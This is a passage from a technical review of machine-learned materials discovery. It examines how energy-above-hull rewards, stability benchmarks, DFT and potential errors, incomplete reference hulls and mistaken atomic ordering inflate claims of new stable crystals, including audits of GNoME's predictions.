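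MatInvent, often listed with these systems, uses the energy only as a filter. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*. They generate crystals with MatterGen, relax them with a potential and discard any that are not unique, novel and less than 100 meV per atom above the hull. The reward depends on some other property of the remaining crystals, such as a band gap of 3 eV, so a crystal 10 meV per atom above the hull has no advantage over one at 90 meV. Even so, most of the retrained generators had SUN scores above 45 per cent, against 38.7 per cent at the start, because only crystals that passed the filter could influence the training.

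Rewarding low energy does not always improve stability. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the negative energy above hull as the reward, with a fixed penalty of 3 eV per atom for invalid structures. Energies improved when the composition was fixed in advance, but stability did not improve when the generator also had to choose the composition. Reinforcement learning with physical rewards substantially improved the language model in *MatMind* (2026), which scored 65.3 per cent on a test of free generation, against 42.1 per cent with ordinary training alone and 44.3 per cent for MatterGen.

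Some researchers have used the evaluation score as the training reward. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) reports training Chemeleon2 on SUN and on a smoother version of it, and finds that optimising either score gave the best results on that score. A high SUN score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability when the generator was trained on SUN than when it was trained on something else.

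### LeMat-GenBench: a common test

Because SUN depends so much on how researchers calculate it, Betala and colleagues built LeMat-GenBench, which applies the same procedure to every generator. It takes 2,500 crystals from each one, removes those with impossible densities, overlapping atoms, implausible charges or similar faults, and tests the rest for uniqueness, novelty and stability. The rejected crystals still count in the total, so a generator cannot improve its percentages by producing invalid structures.

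The benchmark averages energy estimates from three potentials, MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3. Each potential also recalculates the reference crystals, so its hull is built from its own energies. Errors shared by a candidate and the reference crystals then partly cancel, as they do in DFT. Betala and colleagues tested this approach against DFT's stability classifications, using a cutoff of 10 meV per atom. Orb-v3's F1 score, which accounts for both missed stable crystals and false positives and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.66 with a DFT hull and 0.81 with its own. CrystalFormer's reward used the less reliable method, combining energies from an earlier version of Orb with a hull from Alexandria.

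The benchmark's published scores cover 12 generators, all trained on a subset of about 45,000 crystals from the Materials Project. The table lists some of them, along with two older methods and a sample of known crystals.

| Source of crystals | Unique (%) | Novel (%) | Metastable (%) | SUN (%) | mSUN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.1 | 70.5 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 15.8 |
| DiffCSP | 94.8 | 66.2 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
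| WyFormer-DFT | 95.0 | 66.4 | 27.6 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| PLaID++ | 77.8 | 24.2 | 67.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Random filling of known structure types | 97.0 | 94.5 | 15.8 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| Replacing ions in known compounds | 91.6 | 1.4 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Experimental crystals in the Materials Project | 96.8 | 3.7 | 63.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

No generator reached a SUN of 1 per cent. PLaID++ came closest, with 22 successes among 2,500 crystals. MatterGen had the highest mSUN, but it only narrowly beat a method that uses no generative model and instead fills known structure types with random elements in charge-balanced proportions. The comparison favours the random method, because a potential was used to remove its worst failures before the count.

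The low SUN scores partly reflect a very strict test, under which only 2.2 per cent of the experimental crystals counted as stable. The benchmark also scores crystals as submitted, without relaxing them first. With one potential, relaxation raised the stable share for a generator called ADiT from 0.1 to 17.6 per cent.

The choice of reference crystals matters just as much. Betala and colleagues found that 27.2 per cent of PLaID++'s crystals counted as stable against only the small Materials Project subset, but 6.4 per cent did against the full set of about 5 million. DiffCSP's SUN rate was 4.1 per cent with the subset and rounded to zero with the full set.

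### How strongly each design favours low energy

GNoME is more selective than a simple filter, which treats every crystal below its cutoff alike. It sends only the lowest-energy candidate at each composition to DFT and uses stable crystals as the parents of new ones. But its replacement rules do not change in response to the energies, so the search can favour only candidates that those rules generate.

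In MatterGen's basic training, an energy cutoff determines the set of examples, and the network learns to imitate the whole set. The training does not reward it for generating materials with lower energy than those examples. Energy has a stronger effect when researchers explicitly request a value of zero.

CrystalFormer's reward has no such limit. A crystal predicted to lie 500 meV below the hull receives a higher reward than one predicted to lie 50 meV below it, although either would count as stable. Training therefore shifts the generator's choice of elements and structures towards crystals predicted to lie further below the hull. The penalty for departing from the original generator restrains this shift but does not remove the incentive. Strong pressure towards stability can also reduce novelty. PLaID++, also trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest metastable share of the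 12 generators, but fewer than a quarter of its crystals were novel. Betala and colleagues describe it as over-optimised for stability. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related trade-off in CrystalGRPO, where improving the single best structure for a composition reduced the range of alternatives found.

The designs also handle wrong energy estimates differently. If GNoME's networks predict that an unstable crystal is stable, the DFT calculation usually exposes the mistake, and the corrected energy goes into the next round of training. CrystalFormer and Chemeleon2 do not use DFT in the training loop, so if the potential underestimates the energy of some family of crystals, the generator earns a higher reward for producing more of them.

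## Choosing the lowest energies also chooses errors

A search can favour underestimated energies even when it doesn't reward them. Every estimate of a crystal's energy contains some error. If two crystals are equally stable, the one whose estimate is too low is more likely to pass the cutoff, so the crystals that pass tend to be less stable than estimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overvalued the item. It happens even when the errors average zero over the whole pool, because the estimates that pass the cutoff are still too low on average.

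The problem is worse because stable crystals are rare. There are usually more candidates slightly above the hull than slightly below it, so random errors make more unstable crystals look stable than stable crystals look unstable.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the true distances of a pool of candidates from the hull follow a normal distribution with a mean m of 100 meV per atom and a spread (standard deviation) S of 80. A potential estimates each distance with a random error that averages zero and has a spread s of 30. For a candidate with an estimated distance t, the true distance also follows a normal distribution, with

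expected true distance = (s²m + S²t) ÷ (S² + s²)

spread = Ss ÷ √(S² + s²)

For a candidate predicted to lie exactly on the hull, t is zero. The expected true distance is then 900 × 100 ÷ 7,300, or about 12 meV per atom, with a spread of 28. The candidate has about a 33 per cent chance of being stable, meaning that its true distance is zero or less. For an even chance, the predicted energy must be 14 meV below the hull, and for a 90 per cent chance, 55 meV below.

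A more accurate potential helps less than one might expect. For a candidate predicted to lie on the hull, halving the error spread to 15 meV cuts the expected true distance from the hull to about 3 meV, but raises the chance of stability only to 41 per cent. The main benefit is that fewer candidates fall in the doubtful region.

The number of false hits also depends on how many candidates the search examines and where they come from. The table shows three invented pools, each with a cutoff of zero and the original error spread of 30 meV.

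| Pool | Mean true distance (meV per atom) | Predicted stable | Truly stable among these | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 candidates | 100 | 1,210 | 850 | 360 |
| 1,000,000 candidates | 100 | 121,000 | 85,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000,000 less promising candidates | 200 | 9,600 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

Enlarging the pool a hundredfold gives a hundred times as many false hits, but their share stays at about three in ten. The share rises when a search has used up the obvious candidates and has to move on to less promising ones. In the last row, more than half of the hits are false, even though the potential is the same.

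A short list of the lowest estimates is safer. A candidate estimated at 100 meV below the hull is almost certainly stable, even though its expected distance below the hull is about 25 meV less than the estimate. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If a potential occasionally produces very large errors, its most extreme predictions may include many of them.

Real models show the same effect near the hull. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalJev*, examined the published predictions of 65 models for the Matbench Discovery test crystals. Among crystals that a potential trained on Materials Project data placed within 5 meV per atom of the hull, DFT found only 19 to 46 per cent to be stable, depending on the potential. They also derived a formula that needs only the local shape of the pool:

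chance of stability = Φ[(b − κs² − t) ÷ s]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the model's average error near the hull, and κ measures how steeply the number of candidates rises with distance above the hull. The formula's predictions for the 65 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured chances.

Whether such odds are acceptable depends on the cost of a failed attempt. Kang and colleagues calculate that, for these potentials, a cutoff at zero is best only if that cost is between 18 and 48 per cent of the value of a success. Attempts at synthesis can cost more than that, in which case the cutoff should be stricter.

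### How closely potentials match DFT

Matbench Discovery is the main public test of how well models predict DFT stability. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, designed it to resemble a real search. In the original version, models could train on about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project. They then had to classify 215,488 others as stable or unstable. Another group had created these test crystals by swapping chemically similar elements in known structures over five rounds. The models receive only the unrelaxed structures, as they would in a search. A crystal counts as stable if its DFT energy puts it on or below the Materials Project hull, as is the case for 32,942 of the test crystals, about 15 per cent.

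The online leaderboard of Riebesell and colleagues now also includes models trained on much larger datasets. In late November 2026, a potential called DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT ranked first. The table compares it with GNoME's entry, a potential trained on GNoME's data, and others. Precision is the share of crystals predicted to be stable that are also stable in DFT calculations.

| Model | Added | Average error (meV per atom) | Precision (%) | F1 |
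|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | March 2023 | 63 | 51.4 | 0.613 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 57 | 57.7 | 0.669 |
| GNoME's entry | February 2024 | 35 | 84.4 | 0.829 |
| eSEN-30M-MP | March 2025 | 33 | 80.4 | 0.831 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 17 | 93.1 | 0.935 |

GNoME's entry is in the last row of the leaderboard only because it has no results for the other tests that make up the overall ranking. The entry's error is larger than the 11 meV that Merchant and colleagues reported for GNoME's own networks, which they tested on different crystals.

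A low average error doesn't guarantee few false positives. An error of 30 meV won't change the classification of a crystal 200 meV above the hull, but it can easily change that of a crystal 10 meV above it, and the test crystals are most numerous near the hull. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril". They compare CGCNN, an early neural network, with a variant trained on slightly distorted structures. The variant had a lower average error (113 meV per atom, down from 138) but also a lower F1 score (0.500, down from 0.507). Its predictions clustered more tightly around the hull, where even small errors change the classification.

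Every model in the 2025 paper also overestimated the number of stable crystals, and the worst, BOWSR, did so by 133 per cent. Riebesell and colleagues suspect the cause is training data from the Materials Project, which contains an unusually high proportion of stable crystals. A model trained on it may learn to assign low energies even to poor arrangements of atoms. The researchers expected datasets with more high-energy structures to reduce the problem, and the best models on the current leaderboard did train on such datasets.

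Short lists did much better, as expected from the invented example. A potential called EquiformerV2 + DeNS had a precision of 77 per cent over the whole test, but about 97 per cent among the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable. For several older models that estimate energy directly from the unrelaxed structure, however, precision fell to 60 per cent or less within the first 5,000 crystals and then recovered slightly. Some of their highest-ranked predictions were therefore worse than those ranked just below them, as would happen if the models occasionally made gross errors.

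The recent scores may be somewhat inflated. Kang and colleagues found that 99.4 per cent of the test crystals now have a structural counterpart in Alexandria, which supplied training data for the newest potentials. They therefore created 8,000 new candidates, 83 per cent of them without such a counterpart, and ran DFT on random samples. Of the 1,984 sampled candidates with results, 113 (5.7 per cent) were stable. Forecasts based on eight potentials, calibrated on the old test crystals, all overestimated this share, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. A few hundred DFT results from the new pool largely corrected the forecasts, so a search team can measure its own false-hit rate with a modest amount of computation.

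### How closely DFT matches experiment

Running DFT on the selected candidates, as GNoME did, removes most of the errors caused by the potential. But the final list still consists of crystals with unusually low DFT energies, so the selection now favors crystals whose energies DFT underestimates.

Those errors are fairly large. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites an earlier comparison by Bartel's group of calculated and measured energies for 646 decomposition reactions. The average error was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN, the predecessor of r²SCAN. Some of the difference between calculated and measured energies will come from the measurements, but 70 meV is still slightly more than the average distance from the hull in the Materials Project data described earlier. In the invented example,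 if the error spread were 70 instead of 30, the candidate predicted to lie on the hull would have only a one-in-five chance of being stable.

Nobody has measured most of GNoME's compounds, so the available check is to recalculate their energies with a second functional. DeepMind released r²SCAN calculations for part of its list. Aduru analysed all 139,541 of them and found that 13.0 per cent were no longer stable against a Materials Project hull. The GNoME team found a similar share, 13.2 per cent, among the four-element compounds it tested.

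The share of compounds that lost their stability varied widely by type. It was 4.0 per cent for four-element intermetallics (compounds of metals with one another) that contained no rare earths and no metal from the row scandium to zinc. It was 30.7 per cent for four-element oxides that contained a metal from that row but no rare earths, and 42.8 per cent for compounds containing iron.

Crystals only slightly below the hull were also more likely to lose their stability. Among four-element oxides with these metals, including those with rare earths, 40 per cent of the crystals less than 10 meV below the PBE hull lost it, compared with 11 per cent of those 50 to 100 meV below.

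These changes are disagreements between two approximations, and r²SCAN is not necessarily right. Functionals in its family exaggerate the magnetism of metals such as iron, which may explain why so many iron compounds changed, although Aduru did not test this. On average, the recalculation raised the energy above competing phases by 15 meV per atom in the oxides but lowered it by 9 meV per atom in the plain intermetallics. Selection alone should have raised it in both groups, so systematic differences between the calculations must also have contributed.

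Of the Materials Project's stable entries with both kinds of calculation, 14.9 per cent also lost their stability under r²SCAN. After Aduru adjusted for composition, GNoME's rate was only one or two percentage points higher. The test provides almost no evidence about five-element compounds, which make up about a third of GNoME's published list, because DeepMind released r²SCAN results for only 229 of the 177,392 on the list.

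### Which errors cancel

Errors in computed energies do less damage when the competing phases share them. Suppose a method misjudges every atom of element e by a fixed amount δₑ, whatever compound the atom is in. If xₑ is the fraction of the candidate's atoms that belong to that element, the error in the candidate's energy per atom is

Σ xₑδₑ

The competing mixture contains the same elements in the same proportions, so its energy has the same error, and the distance between the candidate and the mixture is correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value* (2026) makes the same point about corrections to potentials: applying a correction of this form consistently does not change the ranking of candidates by distance from the hull.

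Real errors only partly follow this pattern. If a functional overestimates the stability of metallic iron, for instance, every compound that would decompose into metallic iron looks less stable than it is, while compounds with other decomposition products may be unaffected. Systematic errors also cancel only if both sides of the comparison use the same method. Matbench Discovery compares a model's prediction for the candidate with a hull made from DFT energies, so the model's systematic errors cannot cancel. The leaderboard is therefore a harsher test than one in which each potential builds its own hull, as in LeMat-GenBench.

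Bartel and colleagues measured how much models' errors cancel by comparing them with errors of the same sizes assigned at random to the DFT energies. Weak cancellation helps explain why the formula-only models described earlier classified stability so poorly, especially for combinations of elements with few known compounds. CGCNN, which also uses the crystal structure, had an average error of 34 meV per atom in their tests, small enough that the lack of cancellation did little harm.

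DFT benefits more from error cancellation, but its errors don't cancel completely. *Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* (2021) compared 20 pairs of compounds made from the same elements. A model trained partly on experimental data predicted the measured differences within pairs better than the Materials Project's DFT values did. The sample is small, but the model could not have improved on DFT if DFT's errors had cancelled fully.

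Some DFT errors make candidates look too unstable. For example, relaxation can stop at one arrangement of atoms when a lower-energy one is nearby. When Kang and colleagues relaxed 461 candidates again from different starting positions, the stable share of their random sample rose by 0.7 percentage points. A search that relaxes each candidate only once will therefore miss a few stable crystals.

### Missing competitors and a moving hull

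Error cancellation can't correct for a competing phase that is missing from the database. As in the A₃B example, such gaps can only make a candidate look more stable, so these errors don't average to zero even before selection. A search for low energies above the hull will therefore tend to select compositions whose important competitors are missing.

The hull has moved a long way as databases have grown. According to Merchant and colleagues, decades of experiments had supplied about 20,000 computationally stable structures. Computer searches before GNoME raised the number to 48,000, and GNoME raised it to 421,000. The hull is likely to keep moving. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) reports that the share of new entries close to the hull has increased considerably over the years, and these are the most likely to displace others.

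This drift changes the energy above hull and anything else computed from the stable phases. For example, chemists calculate the average voltage of a battery electrode from the known stable compounds it can form as it loses ions, so a newly found compound in that series can change the result. A model trained on an old release learns labels that a later release may change.

Some databases warn users about sparse hulls. AFLOW, for example, marks a hull of two or three elements orange if it has fewer than 200 entries and red if it has fewer than 100 (*aflow.org*, 2022).

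The number of crystals counted as stable depends on the reference set. About 33,000 of the benchmark crystals lie below the Materials Project hull, but only about 20,000 stay on the hull when they are also compared with one another. Riebesell and colleagues kept the fixed hull because otherwise each new crystal could change the score of earlier ones, and they acknowledge that this choice makes the models look more successful. In Aduru's analysis, replacing the Materials Project hull with the fullest one available raised the share of GNoME compounds that were unstable under r²SCAN from 13.0 to 25.8 per cent. The fuller hull may mix energies from different functionals, so the higher figure is less reliable.

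Most of the errors in Kang and colleagues' short list came from the hull rather than the potential. They ran DFT on the 100 new candidates that a potential called ORB-v3 ranked highest. Against the Materials Project hull, 98 were stable, so the potential had been wrong about two. After the team added Alexandria's phases to the hull, only 52 were stable, because the first hull had lacked phases that compete with the other 46. In a random sample from the same pool, the fuller hull reduced the stable share from 5.8 to 1.7 per cent.

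The fuller hull may still be wrong. It consists of the lowest computed energies at each composition, many of them for crystals that nobody has made, so the winner's curse applies to it too. If DFT underestimates a phase's energy, that phase can displace a compound that is really stable. Some of the 46 may therefore be stable after all, and finding out which would take more accurate calculations or laboratory experiments.

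## Disordered crystals listed as new ordered compounds

DFT needs a definite element on every site, so the usual hull contains only ordered reference phases. More DFT results can fill many other gaps in the hull, but they cannot add disordered crystals to it. A search can therefore take a disordered crystal that chemists already know how to make, model it with an ordered arrangement of atoms, find no competing phase with lower energy, and list it as a new stable compound.

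### How a mixture acquires an order

GNoME's entry TbSmSeO₂ is an example. Terbium (Tb) and samarium (Sm) are rare earths, a family of metals with very similar chemistry. Another rare earth, lanthanum, forms the known compound La₂SeO₂, whose unit cell has two equivalent metal sites. If terbium and samarium replaced the lanthanum, either metal could occupy either site. Both carry a charge of +3, and their radii are close, at 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms. Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that the two metals would mix at random across the sites.

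In a calculation on one unit cell, however, terbium must go on one site and samarium on the other. Every cell repeats that choice, so the two metals form alternating layers. In La₂SeO₂, reflecting every atom through a central point swaps the two metal sites and leaves the crystal unchanged. Putting different metals on the two sites breaks this symmetry, so the ordered crystal differs from La₂SeO₂ in symmetry as well as formula.

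The ordered crystal's closest competitors are probably separate grains of Tb₂SeO₂ and Sm₂SeO₂. If no other phase competes, an energy even 1 meV per atom below theirs puts the crystal on the hull, so it counts as stable.

### The entropy of TbSmSeO₂

A crystal with N formula units has 2N metal sites, N of them holding terbium. There are (2N)!/(N!N!) ways to choose those sites, which for large N gives an entropy of 2k ln 2 per formula unit. Random mixing therefore lowers the free energy by

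TS = 2kT ln 2

At 1,000 K, kT is 86 meV, so TS is about 119 meV per formula unit, or 24 meV for each of its five atoms. This is less than the 60 meV per atom for an even mix of two metals because only two of the five atoms take part in the mixing, rather than all of them.

For the order to survive at 1,000 K, the ordered crystal must be about 24 meV per atom lower in energy than the random one. This difference has two parts: how far the ordered crystal lies below the separate grains, and how far the random crystal lies above them. A formula for the second part appears in *Computing formation enthalpies through an explainable machine learning method* (Di Napoli, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of phosphates in which two rare earths share a site:

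mixing energy = m(1 − m)W, where W ≈ YΔV²/6V

Here m is the fraction of one rare earth, Y is the crystal's stiffness (Young's modulus), V is its volume and ΔV is the difference in volume between the two pure compounds. The energy comes from the strain of fitting ions of different sizes into one lattice, so it falls quickly as the sizes become more alike.

For TbSmSeO₂, GNoME's cell has a volume of about 92 cubic ångströms, and the ionic radii suggest that the pure compounds differ in volume by about 5 per cent. Assuming a stiffness of 150 GPa, the formula gives a mixing energy of roughly 9 meV per formula unit, or 2 meV per atom. The formula may not carry over well from phosphates, and Di Napoli and colleagues found it wrong by a factor of about two even for one of the two phosphate structures they studied. But doubling the estimate still gives only 4 meV per atom. The ordered crystal would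 have to lie about 20 meV per atom below the separate grains, and a difference that large seems unlikely when the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size.

At room temperature, TS is only about 7 meV per atom, so order is easier to maintain. But metal atoms hardly move through a solid at that temperature, so a crystal that formed disordered in a furnace usually stays disordered.

Laboratory results support the estimate. *High-entropy effect at rare-earth site in DyNi* (2023) reports a nickel compound in which five neighbouring rare earths share one site in equal amounts, with almost no change in cell size. Rare earths with different charges can stay ordered instead. In *First-principles study of phase stability of Gd-doped EuO and EuS* (2010), a simulated oxide with equal amounts of europium and gadolinium stays ordered up to 840 K. Europium normally has a charge of +2 in this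 kind of oxide and gadolinium +3, so the two are much less interchangeable than terbium and samarium.

Order also becomes harder to maintain as more elements share a site. *Short-range order and local distortions in entropy stabilized oxides* (2024) calculates that an oxide of titanium and zirconium loses its order at 1,290 K, reasonably close to the measured range of 1,333 to 1,433 K. When four metals share the sites, the ideal entropy per metal atom doubles and the calculated temperature falls to 670 K.

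### What Cheetham and Seshadri found

For their audit, published in April 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a selection of the results hosted by the Materials Project, and then drew ten compounds at random from the full list of 384,870. They repeatedly found compounds that matched known ones when similar metals were treated as interchangeable. The table shows some of them, where Ln is any rare earth and M is any metal. The last row comes from the random sample.

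| GNoME entry | Formula after merging similar metals | Known compound with that structure |
|---|---|---|
| TbSmSeO₂ | Ln₂SeO₂ | La₂SeO₂ |
| AcEr₃B₂₄ | MB₆ | LaB₆ |
| TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ | Ln₃Co | Ho₃Co |
| Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂ | Ln₅Ir₃ | Tb₅Ir₃ |
| Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ | Zr₄Ir₂N | Zr₄Ir₂N |

The cell dimensions often show that a predicted compound is related to a known one. Tb₁₆HoEr₃Ir₁₂ has a predicted cell of 10.92 by 6.38 ångströms, compared with 10.905 by 6.299 for Tb₅Ir₃. The cell of AcEr₃B₂₄ is the LaB₆ cell repeated four times along one axis, which gives actinium and erbium separate sites.

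The two chemists found a structural counterpart in the ICSD for each of the ten random entries, and only one entry had the same space group as its counterpart. Not every match was a case of false order. The chemists matched Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ to a known compound by replacing actinium with lanthanum and thallium with rubidium, without merging any sites, so it is a known structure with new elements and may well be ordered.

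The space groups in the full list suggest a wider problem. La₂SeO₂ is centrosymmetric, meaning that reflecting every atom through a certain point leaves the crystal unchanged. The four most common space groups in GNoME's list all lack this symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks it, and that group accounts for about 1 per cent of structures. Pnma and P2₁/c, the two most common groups in the ICSD, each account for about 8 per cent of its structures but only 1.6 and 0.7 per cent of GNoME's, respectively.

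Artificial ordering would produce this pattern, and Cheetham and Seshadri consider it the main cause. But the comparison does not show how many entries are affected, because GNoME's list covers different chemistry from the ICSD. It includes many compounds of four or five elements, and real ordered compounds with that many elements may also be less symmetric than simpler ones.

TbSmF₃₀, the fluoride containing whole fluorine molecules, has too much fluorine as well as an unlikely ordering of its two rare earths. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest that entries with far too many negative ions may come from the difficulty of treating a gas in these calculations. If TbSmF₃₀ separated into TbF₃, SmF₃ and 12 molecules of fluorine gas, three quarters of the compound's atoms would be in the gas. A small error in the energy of the gas relative to fluorine in the crystal could therefore put such a compound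 on the hull.

The audit also covers radioactive elements and proposed battery materials, but those objections concern usefulness rather than structure.

### Praise, DeepMind's reply and the limits of the audit

Cheetham and Seshadri still judged the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, citing the many borides with ratios that chemists would recognise. They were impressed that GNoME had found new compositions for sigma phases, a versatile family of alloys. They had found no strikingly novel compound, but expected the full list to contain some.

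DeepMind responded in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that it stood by all the claims in its paper and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said that its method deliberately used known structures with different elements. That is a fair answer to the complaint that many structures are familiar, since Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say that wholly new structure types are rare. It does not answer the objection about disorder, because if terbium and samarium share their sites, a chemist would make a different compound from the one GNoME listed.

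In the same article, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, gave H₂O₁₁ as another example of implausible chemistry and said that basic quality control seemed to be missing.

All ten compounds had such counterparts, which is informative even though the sample is small. If only three quarters of the list had them, a random draw of ten would give that result about once in 18 tries. The judgements are a larger source of uncertainty, because two experts were looking for resemblances and nobody made the ten compounds to see whether their atoms were ordered. The 250 entries were not a random sample, and Cheetham and Seshadri did not count how many of them had each fault.

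Some ordered relatives of disordered crystals do exist. For example, YRh₂Si is an ordered version of the CeNi₃ structure. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 6 per cent of the ordered crystals in the ICSD belong to a family that also includes a known disordered crystal (*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*). A predicted compound's resemblance to a disordered crystal is therefore a reason to test the prediction, but does not prove it wrong.

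### Merging elements and searching for disordered parents

The easiest remedy is to treat chemically similar metals as one element before checking whether a compound is new, as Cheetham and Seshadri did by hand. They suggest that a search program should account for the very similar chemistry of the rare earths and yttrium, and the virtually identical chemistry of zirconium and hafnium. This would flag most of the entries in the table as probably not new, with almost no extra work, but it would also hide the occasional real compound in which similar metals do order.

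Yamazaki and colleagues automated a more general version that needs no list of similar elements. Their program takes an ordered crystal and looks for a more symmetric space group in which sites holding different elements would become equivalent. It then describes the crystal as disordered, using a label devised by Huang and colleagues that records which elements share each kind of site. Finally, it searches the ICSD for a match, which is the ordered crystal's disordered parent. The method found parents for 21 of 35 compounds reportedly made by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory.

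A program that searches the ICSD for disordered parents of predicted crystals checked 50,000 of GNoME's stable crystals and found parents for only 0.73 per cent. That figure is a lower limit, because the program counts a parent only if someone has recorded a disordered crystal of the same elements. For example, the existence of La₂SeO₂ would not be enough to flag TbSmSeO₂, because their elements differ. GNoME's list includes combinations of elements that experimenters have hardly explored, so most disordered parents would be missing from the ICSD even if they could be made.

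The researchers also tested 10,000 crystals from each of ten generators trained on the same part of the Materials Project. The share with known disordered parents ranged from 3.4 per cent for WyFormer, which builds crystals from symmetry rules, to 14.2 per cent for MiAD, which places every atom separately. The share for MatterGen, which also places atoms separately, was 6.9 per cent. For most generators that place atoms separately, about half or more of the matches had no symmetry apart from the repetition of the cell, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of ICSD structures.

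An energy cutoff would not remove these crystals. Yamazaki and colleagues relaxed examples from MiAD and MatterGen with DFT and found that roughly 80 to 90 per cent were within 100 meV per atom of the Materials Project hull. An ordered arrangement of a real disordered crystal often has low energy because the structure itself is sound.

### Predicting disorder from a formula

A classifier can flag a formula as likely to be disordered even when nobody has recorded a disordered parent. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict from a formula alone whether different elements will share a site. They used 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Of these, 65 per cent were ordered, so calling every structure ordered would be right 65 per cent of the time. On test structures, a rule based on how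 often each pair of elements shares a site was 75 per cent accurate, and the network was 90 per cent accurate.

The network classified between 80 and 84 per cent of GNoME's compounds as probably disordered, depending on how much confidence the team required. For Materials Project compounds not matched to an ICSD entry, the range was 39 to 47 per cent. Jakob and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. GNoME has more compounds of four or more elements, which are more often disordered. Its search also excluded compositions already in databases that had drawn on the ordered part of the ICSD. This removed many known ordered compounds but left disordered ones that the search could report as new.

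The stricter setting wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of ordered compounds in the ICSD test. If that rate held for GNoME, false alarms could explain very little of the 80 per cent. But GNoME's compositions differ greatly from the training examples, so Jakob and colleagues consider the result significantly uncertain. The network identified only 16 of the 23 A-Lab compounds with known disordered forms. It flagged TaCr₂O₆, the compound the MatterGen team made, and every compound in the random audit of ten except Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈. Jakob and colleagues point out that the ICSD has few compounds of actinium and its neighbours, but the network may be right about this one, since its match was the one that required no merging.

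The figures of 0.73 and 80 per cent differ mostly because Yamazaki and colleagues counted disordered parents already in the experimental record, while Jakob and colleagues predicted what would happen if someone made the compounds. Neither figure is a measured rate of disorder in GNoME.

A small laboratory test supports the classifier of Jakob and colleagues. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. The classifier had predicted a more than 50 per cent chance of disorder for 14 of the compounds. The team judged that none of these 14 formed the predicted structure and that nine formed a disordered version of it. For three of the nine,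 however, the X-ray data fitted the ordered structure equally well, since this kind of measurement cannot distinguish elements as similar as, for example, iron and cobalt.

Merging the rare earths, or merging zirconium with hafnium, would not have identified any of these nine. The element pairs that mixed or may have mixed included copper with palladium, molybdenum with iridium, and nickel with platinum.

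Rapid cooling after melting can freeze disorder in place, so the team also heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Hf₂MoIr and Sc₃Pd₂Cu still lacked the predicted order. In Hf₂MoIr, molybdenum and iridium should together occupy half the sites in a fixed pattern. If they mix at random on those sites, the added entropy lowers the free energy by about 38 meV per atom at that temperature, while the ordered crystal was only 12 meV below its competitors in the Open Quantum Materials Database. The disordered form may therefore be the stable one at 1,000 °C, though Di Gianluca and colleagues note that a week may have been too short for the atoms to order.

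Their successes show that low predicted disorder is a useful sign that a compound will form an ordered crystal. Eleven compounds had a predicted chance of disorder below 20 per cent, lay below that database's hull and passed a computed test of their vibrations. Eight of them formed an ordered crystal of the right composition, while none of the other 23 compounds did. Two of the eight had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable, and three of the eight, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new compounds. The filter came from the same 34 results, so it needs testing on a fresh set.

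### Calculating the free energy

A classifier that sees only a formula cannot identify which elements will mix, or at what temperature. A free-energy calculation can. The usual starting point is a cluster expansion, the simplified energy model fitted to ordered arrangements. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) gives its formula:

E = Σ m J Π

The sum runs over small groups of sites, such as pairs and triplets. For each kind of group, m is the number of times it occurs, J is its fitted energy and Π describes which elements occupy it. A computer can evaluate this formula quickly enough to try millions of atom swaps at a chosen temperature. The simulation rejects some of the swaps that raise the energy. Repeating the simulation at different temperatures shows where the order disappears.

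The fit has to be accurate because the energies involved are small. The review cites typical errors of about 8 meV per atom for simpler rock-salt oxides, but 35 meV for one containing lithium, manganese, oxygen and fluorine. The larger error exceeds the whole entropy term in TbSmSeO₂. Vibrations can matter too. In one model alloy, including them halved the temperature at which the elements began to mix.

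Researchers can use less computation by calculating the DFT energy of a single cell that imitates a random mixture, then subtracting the temperature times the ideal mixing entropy. They can compare this estimate with the energy of the ordered crystal. *Compositional and Oxygen-Vacancy Effects on Phase Stability and Electronic Properties* (2025) finds that ideal entropy gives a reasonable first description of stability trends in a group of rare-earth oxides.

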